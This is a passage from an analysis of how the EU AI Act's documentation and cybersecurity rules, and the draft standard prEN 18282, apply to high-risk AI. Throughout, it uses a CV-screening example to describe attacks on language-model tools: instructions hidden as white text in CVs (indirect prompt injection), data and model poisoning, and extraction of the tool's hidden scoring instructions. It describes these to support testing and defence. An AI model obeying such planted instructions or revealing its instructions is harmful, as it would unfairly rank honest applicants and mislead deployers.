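The provider must also write instructions for use for the deployer. Article 13 requires these to state the level of cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". Annex IV does not expressly require that level, since point 2(h) covers only measures. The words "tested and validated" imply that a security test has taken place, which is a further reason to think that testing is compulsory. Point 1(h) makes the instructions part of the technical documentation, so an authority sees the stated level too.

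It is not obvious what a "level" of cybersecurity would look like. Article 13 clearly requires metrics for accuracy but doesn't clearly require them for cybersecurity, so a provider might try to write only that the level is "high". A recruiter would learn much more if the provider wrote that, for example, 3% of CVs with hidden instructions received a better score in tests, and listed the kinds of instruction it tried.

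The instructions must also give the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates and how often they are due. This partly clarifies "lifecycle", which Article 15 leaves undefined. A provider that tells customers to expect five years of use will find it hard to argue that its security duties ended after two.

Full disclosure to deployers can also help attackers. A supermarket's recruiters can check for hidden text if they know that it sometimes works, but applicants may see a leaked copy of the same instructions. A provider could reasonably tell deployers about the weakness and the precaution to take, and keep the exact wording that defeats the filter in the technical documentation, which is safer because authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. The Act doesn't spell out this division, and it requires the instructions to be "complete", so a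 provider that withholds too much risks breaching that requirement.

### Before the sale, and for ten years after it

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and to keep it up to date. A provider that starts writing only when an authority asks for the documentation has already broken the rule, and the authority may be able to tell from the dates on the test reports.

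Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. The same period applies to its quality management documents, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. Member states must arrange for these documents to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes.

The Act is less clear about when the ten years begin for software that stays on sale for a long time. It defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system, which suggests a single starting date. If so, a provider whose CV tool first goes on sale in December 2027 could discard the file in December 2037, even if employers still use the tool. But a recital in the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation refers to placing "individual units" of the same type and model on the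 market, which could mean that each sale starts a new period. Counting from the last sale is the cautious choice.

The logs that the system generates in use have a much shorter minimum retention period. Article 19 generally requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An authority investigating a suspected attack two years later may therefore find all the test reports from before the sale but no record of what the tool did on the day of the suspected attack.

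### One file for products, and a shorter form for smaller firms

AI in a surgical robot falls under both the AI Act and the medical devices regulation. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer draws up a single set of documents with everything that both laws require. This rule covers products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly. A single set should help with security, because one team can analyse an attack together with the injury it could cause, such as a manipulated image that leads the robot to cut in the wrong place.

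The content of this single file may still change, because the Commission may limit Articles 11 and 15 for such products. It must specify any limits by 2 August 2027.

Smaller firms may provide the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner". The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. The 2026 regulation extended it to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but, in the lawmakers' view, face similar administrative burdens. A Council of the European Union document lists the extension among the Commission's proposals to simplify compliance.

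A firm that chooses this option must use the Commission's simplified form. The regulation sets no deadline for that form, although it sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for a template for plans to monitor systems after sale. No simplified form appears to be available as of December 2026.

The regulation simplifies how a firm presents the information but keeps the same list of elements. A start-up must still cover its cybersecurity measures, tests and risk management, and the documentation must still demonstrate compliance. Its quality will depend heavily on the design of the form. A single box for "cybersecurity measures" would encourage a one-line answer, whereas a few specific questions about attackers, tests and known weaknesses could produce a better file than a large company's much longer one. Because most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, the form could become the most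 common kind of technical documentation.

The form also protects a small firm less than it may seem to. Notified bodies must accept it for the conformity assessment, but the regulation doesn't require the same of the national authorities that check products already on the market. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand "all the information and documentation necessary" to demonstrate conformity. A start-up that fills in the short form and throws away its test logs could therefore pass its assessment but later be unable to supply the documents an authority demands.

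## Which standards will fill in the detail, and how far along are they?

As of December 2026, neither of the standards that matter most for Article 15 is finished. The cybersecurity standard exists as a complete draft, while the robustness standard became a separate project only in August.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. In June 2025 it replaced this with an amended request, M/613, written for the Act as adopted. Both went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 European countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

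The request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, according to a letter the European Commission sent to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The list omits Article 9, on risk management, although the Commission counts the risk management draft among the main standards covering the request. Because the request includes Article 15, the standards have to cover both robustness and cybersecurity.

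The scope in the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word. It also adds "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Article 15 contains no such criteria, and they are the main thing a provider needs from the standard.

### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

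The first request set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The extension was hardly realistic, because it came in June, when no draft on quality management or cybersecurity had yet gone out for public comment. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had told readers in April to expect delays.

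A European standard normally goes through two votes by national standards bodies. The first comes during *enquiry*, when each body collects comments from anyone interested and votes on the committee's draft. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this route so that the AI standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. They told JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If a draft passed the enquiry vote, the members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version of the standard.

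Suppose a security researcher comments that a test in the cybersecurity draft misses a common way of hiding instructions in a CV. Under the normal procedure, the committee could correct the test before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, a positive vote could lead to a published standard with the gap still in it. If the Commission then accepted the standard, a CV-screening tool that passed the weak test would benefit from the presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it.

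CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that work on the next version starts immediately after publication. This is a reasonable defence, since without a standard every provider has to make up its own tests, many of which would presumably be worse. But it depends on the next version arriving quickly, and the committee has a poor record of meeting deadlines.

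The quality management draft was the first to reach the enquiry vote, and it failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that too few countries voted in favour and that they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputes over them.

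### Where each standard stands

In the numbers of these documents, "EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.

| Document | Subject | Latest known step | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Yes, for the requirements it covers |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 | No |
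| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to the Commission before enquiry, around the end of 2025; still in development in July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1, -2 and -3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development in July 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered as its own project, 4 August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by mid-June 2026; still in development in July | No |

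Despite a failed vote, the quality management standard went from the start of its enquiry to legal effect in about a year. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's official quality and standards portal, listed it as published by July. The Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

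Providers could easily confuse EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management that many companies already use. CEN and CENELEC have been considering adopting 42001 as a European standard, but they don't intend it to give a presumption of conformity under the Act. The European Commission had assessed 42001 for that role and rejected it, because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act and its management system has a different overall aim. A company with a 42001 certificate still has to show separately that it meets Article 17.

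As of December 2026, neither CEN nor CENELEC appears to have announced how countries voted on prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard. If its enquiry lasted roughly three months, as the quality management one did, it would have closed in August. The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but it had also scheduled the enquiry for August 2025, and the enquiry began more than eight months late.

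Publication early in 2027 is still plausible. If the enquiry vote was positive, the committee can skip the formal vote. If it was negative, a rough guide is the quality management draft, which was published less than six months after its enquiry failed. The Commission then took at least two and a half months to cite it. At that speed, a cybersecurity standard published in mid-January could gain legal effect around April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about eight months to use it before their duties begin on 2 December. That is enough time to rerun tests and rewrite documents, but perhaps not to redesign a product that fails.

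Robustness is much further behind, and seems to have gone backwards. In February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both robustness and accuracy. ETUC reported that the working group had finished its final version and was about to send it to the Commission ahead of the enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité listed 18229-2 as a draft on transparency, and its selection of major standards had no entry for accuracy or robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate Part 5 on robustness.

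The working group can presumably reuse much of its earlier text, so the robustness standard may be further along than its new start date suggests. But if it needs a year from enquiry to citation, as the quality management standard did, its enquiry would have to begin almost at once for it to take effect by December 2027. Providers of Annex III systems should probably plan to show robustness without the standard. Makers of surgical robots and other Annex I products have until August 2028, so they have a better chance of being able to use it.

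### From publication to legal effect

Before the Commission cites a published standard in the Official Journal, it must check the text. It plans to do this itself, with staff of its AI Office and help from the JRC, although it often hires outside consultants for standards in other fields. The reviewers will use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard must:

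- fit the law without reinterpreting it;
- leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain tests that other people can reproduce and that show compliance objectively;
- set requirements for the product, and not for the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

These criteria suit a standard for toy seams better than one for AI security. Two laboratories that pull on the same seam should get almost the same number, but two teams that try to manipulate the same CV tool may get very different results, because the results depend heavily on the attackers' skill and on what they think of trying. The criterion about products could also be a problem, since the cybersecurity draft covers organisational as well as technical measures. For example, a rule about who may edit the training data is at least partly a rule about the company.

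In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials did a trial run of the review on all the drafts then in existence. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission now also receives drafts before the enquiry, which should reduce the chance of a late rejection. It has had officials in the committee throughout, with seven there at the time of its letter to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote.

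Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. If researchers later showed that the standard's tests for poisoned training data were useless, the Commission could withdraw the presumption of conformity for that part and leave the rest in place. A provider that had relied on those tests would need other evidence.

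### If the standards come too late or fall short

Under Article 41, if the standards bodies miss a deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which are technical rules in the form of EU legislation. A provider that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that departs from common specifications has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

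In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", although it would seem to have grounds to adopt them because the standards bodies have missed two deadlines. It wanted to keep supporting JTC 21 and would reconsider if it received standards that failed its assessment. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

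The Commission has good reasons for this reluctance. It values the expertise and agreement of the industry that has to use the standards, and a dozen officials could not easily replace a committee of almost 200 people. A second set of rules might also appear just before the standard it was meant to replace, and some providers would then have to redo their work. Waiting seems sensible for cybersecurity, since a complete draft is already out for a vote.

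The argument is weaker for robustness. If the new draft isn't in enquiry by spring 2027, it is very unlikely to help Annex III providers in time. Common specifications would be no more likely to help unless the Commission started on them well before December. Guidance would be quicker and might be good, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

Critics care who sits on the committee because a standard on AI security involves choices that are not purely technical. If 3% of CVs with hidden instructions receive a better score than they deserve, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and a wrong decision harms, among others, honest applicants who have no say in it.

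In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working papers to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

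Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that this answer was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. The Court later ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

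The Commission replied that Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted it incompletely. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, but maintained that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the standard meets the law. It also said that it couldn't see the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

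On whether the committee is balanced, the Commission cited a survey of its members in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of respondents. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and cautions that they may not be representative. A majority of 146 could be as few as 74 people, who would make up only 38% of the committee if everyone who did not answer worked for industry. The "independent" experts could also include consultants with corporate clients, which the complaint wanted them to disclose.

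A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. At a January seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), a trade union presenter complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Unions may submit opinions, but these have "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) doesn't have 34 experts to send to them.

The EU does help such groups pay for the work. According to the European Commission, the EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, for work on standards in all subjects. Some also have real responsibility in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, while a different working group handles cybersecurity.

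The hardest question is how to handle companies that help write the tests for their own products. Corporate Europe Observatory suggested rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every AI provider and, with them, much of the expertise. This seems right, particularly for security, where the people who run a system often know its weaknesses best. But the proposal also covered disclosure, and on that the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. The committee could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone, and readers could then judge whether a lenient test came mainly from companies that would benefit from it.

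CEN and CENELEC said in a reply attached to the Commission's that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a committee website, an online discussion group and the inclusiveness newsletter. Their rules still keep working documents inside the organisations involved. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without prior consent, the identity or employer of anyone who contributed information that isn't in the official minutes.

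The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews their standards, and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, but left the Commission free to choose how far to go. Her office announced the decision two days later under a sterner-sounding headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

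### Who may read them

Most laws are free to read, but standards bodies sell their standards. An online shop sells the cybersecurity draft as a download, with a free sample that includes the table of contents and introduction. The price matters little to a large provider, but more to a start-up that needs several standards or to a job applicant who wants to know what a CV tool had to withstand.

The Court of Justice dealt with paid access on 5 March 2024, in a case often called *Malamud*. Public.Resource.Org, founded by Carl Malamud, and another organisation had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, and the Commission had refused. The Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure prevailed, because the standards' legal effects make them part of EU law.

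The European Commission accepts this but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On this reading, anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, while prEN 18282 remains a commercial product. The Commission believes it must refuse access to preparatory documents, such as experts' contributions, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

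The position on finished standards follows closely from the judgment, but the position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants is less certain. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might apply to those documents too. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission for some of them in 2025, and the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. The group did not ask for a review, so the legal question remains untested.

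Outsiders can comment on a draft standard during the enquiry, before the standard has legal effect. National standards bodies run the enquiry, according to a presentation in a Council of the European Union document, so a security researcher in Lisbon comments through the Portuguese body. But a researcher who first sees the draft at that stage has only a few months to study it, and under the October 2025 shortcut a valid objection may have to wait for the next version. Earlier access to the draft would therefore improve the cybersecurity standard more than free copies after citation would.

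The European Economic and Social Committee is an official advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. Its paper *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* recommends easier public access to standards and clearer governance of the committees that write them. Free access would reduce standards bodies' sales income, which somebody would have to replace. Common specifications would avoid that problem because the EU publishes its legislation free of charge, but the Commission would have to draft them.

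## What evidence does the draft cybersecurity standard ask for?

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers the steps a provider takes from describing its system to testing its defences and recording the results. The free sample of the May 2026 draft from CEN and CENELEC contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the full table of contents, which shows the subjects covered. The sample leaves out the requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, so only buyers of the draft can see how strict it is on each subject.

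The strictness of a clause often depends on its verb. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. A reader can't tell from a heading such as "Composite and red-team testing" whether the testing is required, recommended or only possible.

### Describing the system and its weaknesses

Clause 5 sets out a general framework, including "required outcomes". Clauses 6 to 9 cover the analysis a provider carries out before choosing defences.

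Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection. For a CV-screening tool, the assets might include the training records, the model's weights and the instructions that tell the model how to score an application. Annex D lists AI-specific assets in about two pages. It is the only annex that the committee marked as normative, which means that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it.

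Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and clause 8 covers threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as a language model's inability to separate its instructions from the text of a CV. A threat is something that could exploit the weakness, such as an applicant who hides white text in a CV to get an interview. Each clause has a sub-clause linking it to the other and to the measures in clause 10. A reader of the finished file should therefore be able to see which defence is meant to stop which attack. Point 2(h) of Annex IV alone wouldn't guarantee this.

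Older standards lacked this kind of analysis. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, pointed out that a company complies with ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard on managing information security, as an organisation. The right security measures depend on the system, so a company's certificate is little evidence of how secure its CV tool is.

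Under clause 9, the provider decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The results feed into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act already requires, and the draft doesn't set up a separate one.

The draft uses two definitions of risk that may not fit together well. Its general definition comes from the AI Act and concerns the probability and severity of harm. Its definition of "cybersecurity risk" comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns "loss or disruption", and a note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". If white text in an application moves a weak applicant ahead of a strong one, the strong applicant is harmed but the provider may lose nothing, so a provider using only the second definition could rate the risk as minor.

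The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and the link to the Article 9 process should make the analysis consider the rejected applicant again. But the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 partly because that standard used "risk" differently from the Act, so its reviewers have good reason to look at this note.

The draft's definition of "circumstances" is also odd, because it covers short-term conditions and leaves long-term factors to the "environment". Anyone can send the CV tool a file, and because that is permanent, it would count as environment. But Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", which surely include permanent ones. The provider probably has to describe both anyway, since clause 6 also has a heading on operational context.

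### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, on measures, is the longest part of the draft at about 12 pages. It has 25 sub-clauses, one for each combination of the five attacks and five verbs that the committee took from Article 15(5). The rows and columns of the table below follow the draft's headings, but the entries are illustrations for a CV tool and do not come from the draft.

| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
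|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict who can add training records | Look for a sudden rise in hires from one college | Halt the next retraining | Delete the doctored records and retrain | Cap the share of records from any one source |
| Model poisoning | Use ready-made models only from vetted suppliers | Search for code words that change the ranking | Take the model out of service | Install a clean model | Compare rankings with a second model |
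| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Train the model on reworded CVs | Look for many near-identical uploads | Block the account | Retrain on the CVs that worked | Send sudden jumps in score to a recruiter |
| Confidentiality attacks | Hide exact scores from applicants | Look for thousands of invented CVs | Suspend access | Retrain without the exposed data | Limit uploads per day |
| Model flaws | Check before sale whether length affects the score | Monitor the same effect in use | Warn recruiters | Correct the model | Have a person review very long CVs |

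The sample defines two of the verbs. "Detect" includes spotting attempted as well as successful attacks. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

The grid makes gaps easy to see. A provider whose only measure against adversarial examples is training its model on reworded CVs fills one box and leaves four empty. Some of those gaps may be justified, since the scope keeps the Act's phrase "where appropriate", but an assessor can see which ones to ask about. The British Standards Institution's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* reproduces an early version of the Commission's request, which called only for measures to "prevent and control" attacks. The longer list suits AI better because no defence stops every attack, so it is also important to detect the successful ones and repair the damage.

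Clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", is the least developed part, but probably the one that a CV tool built on a language model needs most. It comes after the grid and isn't divided into the five kinds of measure. In the German edition of the CEN and CENELEC draft, it starts on the same page as clause 11, so it takes up less than a page. Indirect prompt injection presumably belongs there. The committee may also deal with it under adversarial attacks or among the examples in Annex A, but the headings give a provider much less to work through than they do for poisoned training data.

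The draft standard's scope includes organisational measures, but Annex B, which covers management systems and good software engineering practice, contains only recommendations. This may be deliberate, because the Commission wants standards to set requirements for the product, not the company.

### The tests

Clause 11 names five kinds of test:

- *Poisoning resistance testing.* A tester might add doctored records to a copy of the training data and measure how far the rankings move.
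- *Adversarial testing.* The tester looks for inputs that make the finished model err.
- *Confidentiality testing.* The tester tries to extract training data, the model itself or its hidden instructions.
- *Model or algorithm exploitation testing.* This seems to correspond to "model flaws", such as a preference for long CVs.
- *Composite and red-team testing.* People combine methods as a real attacker might, for example by first extracting the scoring instructions and then writing a CV to suit them.

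The clause also has a heading on the events in a system's life that trigger a test.

The draft standard covers adversarial testing in the most detail, with separate sub-clauses on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. The last sub-clause is a valuable addition to Annex IV. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which words raise the score most, while an applicant who only learns whether he got an interview has far less information. If a provider reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, the figure means little unless the reader knows which of the two the tester was imitating.

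Red-team testing may be the draft's largest addition to the Act, which probably doesn't require it. If clause 11.8 uses "shall", a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will have to organise this testing, which could be among the more expensive parts of the standard for a small firm. If the clause uses "should", a provider could skip the testing and still follow the standard.

The draft standard does not ask for a separate test for prompt injection. A competent tester would include hidden instructions in the adversarial tests or the red team's work, but it is less certain that the draft requires this.

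### The records

Clause 12 lists the records the draft standard asks for, and most of them match the earlier steps. The provider documents the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, cybersecurity risks, and technical measures with their tests. The final heading covers the instructions for use.

These headings would fill several of the gaps in Annex IV. The records of circumstances and threats together come close to a threat model. Measures and tests share a heading, so an assessor should find a filter's description next to the results showing how often it failed. No heading mentions a software bill of materials, although the asset list might overlap with one.

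Point 7 of Annex IV lets a provider cite a harmonised standard by title and number, but a provider that cited prEN 18282 would still have to keep the records required by clause 12. Without them, it wouldn't be following the standard and couldn't rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives some idea of what such records might contain for a recruitment tool. It turns the Act into questions for the provider, at least 21 of them on Article 15(5). One is which techniques the provider uses to detect poisoning, such as anomaly detection on incoming data. Others are who is responsible for penetration tests and their documentation, and whether the provider collects logs securely enough to investigate an incident. A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model also has to explain how it learns of that model's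 vulnerabilities and what protection its contract gives.

These questions are sensible, and a small firm could start on them today. But a provider could truthfully answer those on poisoning, adversarial inputs and model flaws without giving any success rates, because they are about which measures exist or whether the provider has dealt with the problem.

### How objective are the "objective criteria"?

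The scope refers to "objective criteria" for whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but that sentence predates the draft. It appears word for word in the original project proposal reproduced by BSI, which the committee based on the March 2024 text of the Act. The sentence therefore describes the committee's plan and is weak evidence that the draft contains such criteria.

The obvious place for such criteria is clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". In the German edition of the CEN and CENELEC draft, its heading is on the same page as the headings for red-team testing and the first three parts of the documentation clause, so it can hardly be longer than a few paragraphs.

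The draft could set criteria elsewhere, such as in the parts on required outcomes (clause 5) and risk acceptance (clause 9), or in the 25 sub-clauses on measures. However, the parts on outcomes and risk acceptance are also under a page each, and the 25 sub-clauses average less than half a page. That is enough room for a rule such as "set a limit before the test and record the result", but not for separate limits for surgical robots, exam-marking software and CV tools.

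Such a rule would be objective in one sense, since an assessor can check the dates to see whether the provider set the limit before getting the result. But the provider would still choose the limit. One firm might accept that 1% of hidden instructions succeed and another might accept 20%, and both could pass. The word "adequately" in the standard's scope seems to imply a stricter requirement, and an honest job applicant who loses an interview to someone who hid instructions in white text would want one.

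The committee can reasonably argue that the science may not support a numerical limit. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that much of the work on adversarial examples and on measuring robustness was still active research, that results were often not comparable, and that existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness. They considered some areas not yet mature enough to standardise fully, and the draft's introduction suggests that the committee still agrees. If it had set a limit anyway, providers could have gained a presumption of conformity by meeting a number that nobody could justify.

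The committee could still have specified the test method without setting a pass mark. If every provider of a CV tool had to run the same kinds of attack, with the same assumptions about the attacker, and report the result in the instructions for use, a supermarket chain could compare two tools. Clauses 11 and 12 have headings for all the necessary parts, but whether they produce comparable figures depends on how much freedom they give providers in designing the tests.

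### Risks that remain, and measures that replace others

The introduction to the CEN and CENELEC draft gives four principles for applying it. Two are about scope. The draft is for high-risk systems but can be used for others, and it adds to conventional cybersecurity and other requirements without replacing them. The other two affect how much evidence a provider needs.

Principle 4 states that cybersecurity risks can't all be eliminated and that following the document doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. Its aim is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". This matches the more workable requirement in Article 15(5), that technical solutions be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

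Principle 4 could encourage providers to document their systems more honestly. If a standard implied that a compliant system withstands every attack, a provider would have a strong reason to leave out the test in which white text worked. Under Principle 4, it can report the failure, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and still claim to follow the standard. A careless provider could cite the same principle to excuse every successful attack, but the word "evidence-based" should limit this, because a provider that never measured a risk has no evidence that it was small.

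Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where particular techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because a small firm that rents access to another company's language model can't retrain it on reworded CVs. It might instead strip invisible text from every file and have a person check unusual scores.

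In a good justification, the firm would explain why it could not use the usual technique and give test results for the replacement. In a poor one, it would say that retraining was too expensive and that it considers its filter sufficient. The principle doesn't distinguish between the two, which may be a problem when the Commission checks the standard for arbitrary choices. Whether the standard rules out poor justifications therefore depends largely on what clause 12 requires a justification to contain.

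The drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC follow do not allow requirements in the introduction to a standard, but Principle 3, which is in the introduction, looks very much like a conditional requirement. If clauses 5 to 12 do not repeat it, an authority could argue that a provider who replaced a required measure has departed from the standard and lost the presumption of conformity for that part. The provider would answer that, according to the introduction, the document "needs to be interpreted" in line with the principles. Moving Principle 3 into clause 10 would easily avoid this argument.

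### Definitions that fit images better than CVs

The definition of an attack can determine which part of the grid it belongs to, and so what the provider has to test. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", which causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is noise added to an image. Article 15(5) refers to inputs designed to make the model err, with no limit on the size of the change. The idea of a small change was already in the ENISA study, which Bezombes and colleagues based partly on earlier work by Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

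For an image, "small" has a fairly natural meaning: the pixels change so little that a person sees no difference. Whether a change to text is small depends on whether one measures the number of letters changed, the change in meaning or what a reader can see. Adding the single word "never" before "managed a team of twelve" reverses the meaning. An applicant who has a chatbot rewrite his CV in the style the tool scores highly may change every sentence without changing a single qualification. A hundred words of white text are a large addition, but the recruiter sees none of them.

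A provider looking for an easy test could therefore swap a few letters in each CV and report excellent results. The draft's definition of model evasion makes this harder to defend, because it covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. Clause 10.3 deals with adversarial attacks and model evasion together, so the better reading includes the rewritten CV. Dropping the word "small" would be simpler. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, omits it and refers to "specially crafted inputs".

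The draft covers data poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Article 15(5) mentions only the training data set, and so does ETSI's definition. The draft adds data that a system uses "during inference or retrieval processes", meaning while it is in use. This is an improvement because many tools built on language models look up documents before they answer. A CV tool might retrieve the company's notes on what makes a good warehouse manager, and someone who altered those notes could change the ranking without altering the training data.

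The definition of poisoning is clumsily worded because it starts with data "used to train the model" and then includes data that doesn't train it. A note also equates poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. In that standard, the phrase covers almost any ordinary processing of data, so the comparison will confuse more readers than it helps.

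Unlike the Act, the draft defines indirect prompt injection. It also defines a direct form, in which the attacker gives the system instructions as part of the interaction. Instructions hidden in white text in a CV are clearly indirect if a recruiter uploads the file. If the applicant uploads it through the company's website, one could call them direct, since the applicant is then the person interacting with the system. A sensible tester would try both routes, whichever label applies.

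Putting false facts in the reference notes is data poisoning. If the altered notes contain an instruction to the model, the attack is also indirect prompt injection. The draft standard has five sub-clauses of measures for data poisoning, while indirect prompt injection probably falls under the short clause 10.6, so a provider would do well to use the data poisoning measures for both.

Two other definitions affect who and what the standard covers. Confidentiality attacks include extracting a system's hidden instructions, so a test for a CV tool should check whether an applicant can get it to reveal how it scores. The definition of "cybersecurity for AI systems" refers to "malicious" third parties, as Recital 76 does, while the draft's introduction uses "unauthorized", as Article 15(5) does. Article 15(5) should prevail because it is binding, but the draft would be clearer if it used one word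 throughout.

### ETSI's standard and ISO/IEC 27090

Two finished documents cover much of the same material as the draft. ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and it is free to download. It has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

The ETSI standard arranges its requirements by phase, which helps it cover topics that a grid of attacks can miss. One principle covers the proper disposal of data and models, for which prEN 18282 has no heading. Another covers the documentation of data, models and prompts. The ETSI standard is much shorter, with about six pages of principles, and it applies to AI systems generally, so it can't go as deeply into each attack.

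ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard on security threats to AI. ISO's summary, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes it as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats such as data poisoning and model theft. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The European committee adapted its definition of data poisoning from an earlier draft of the standard.

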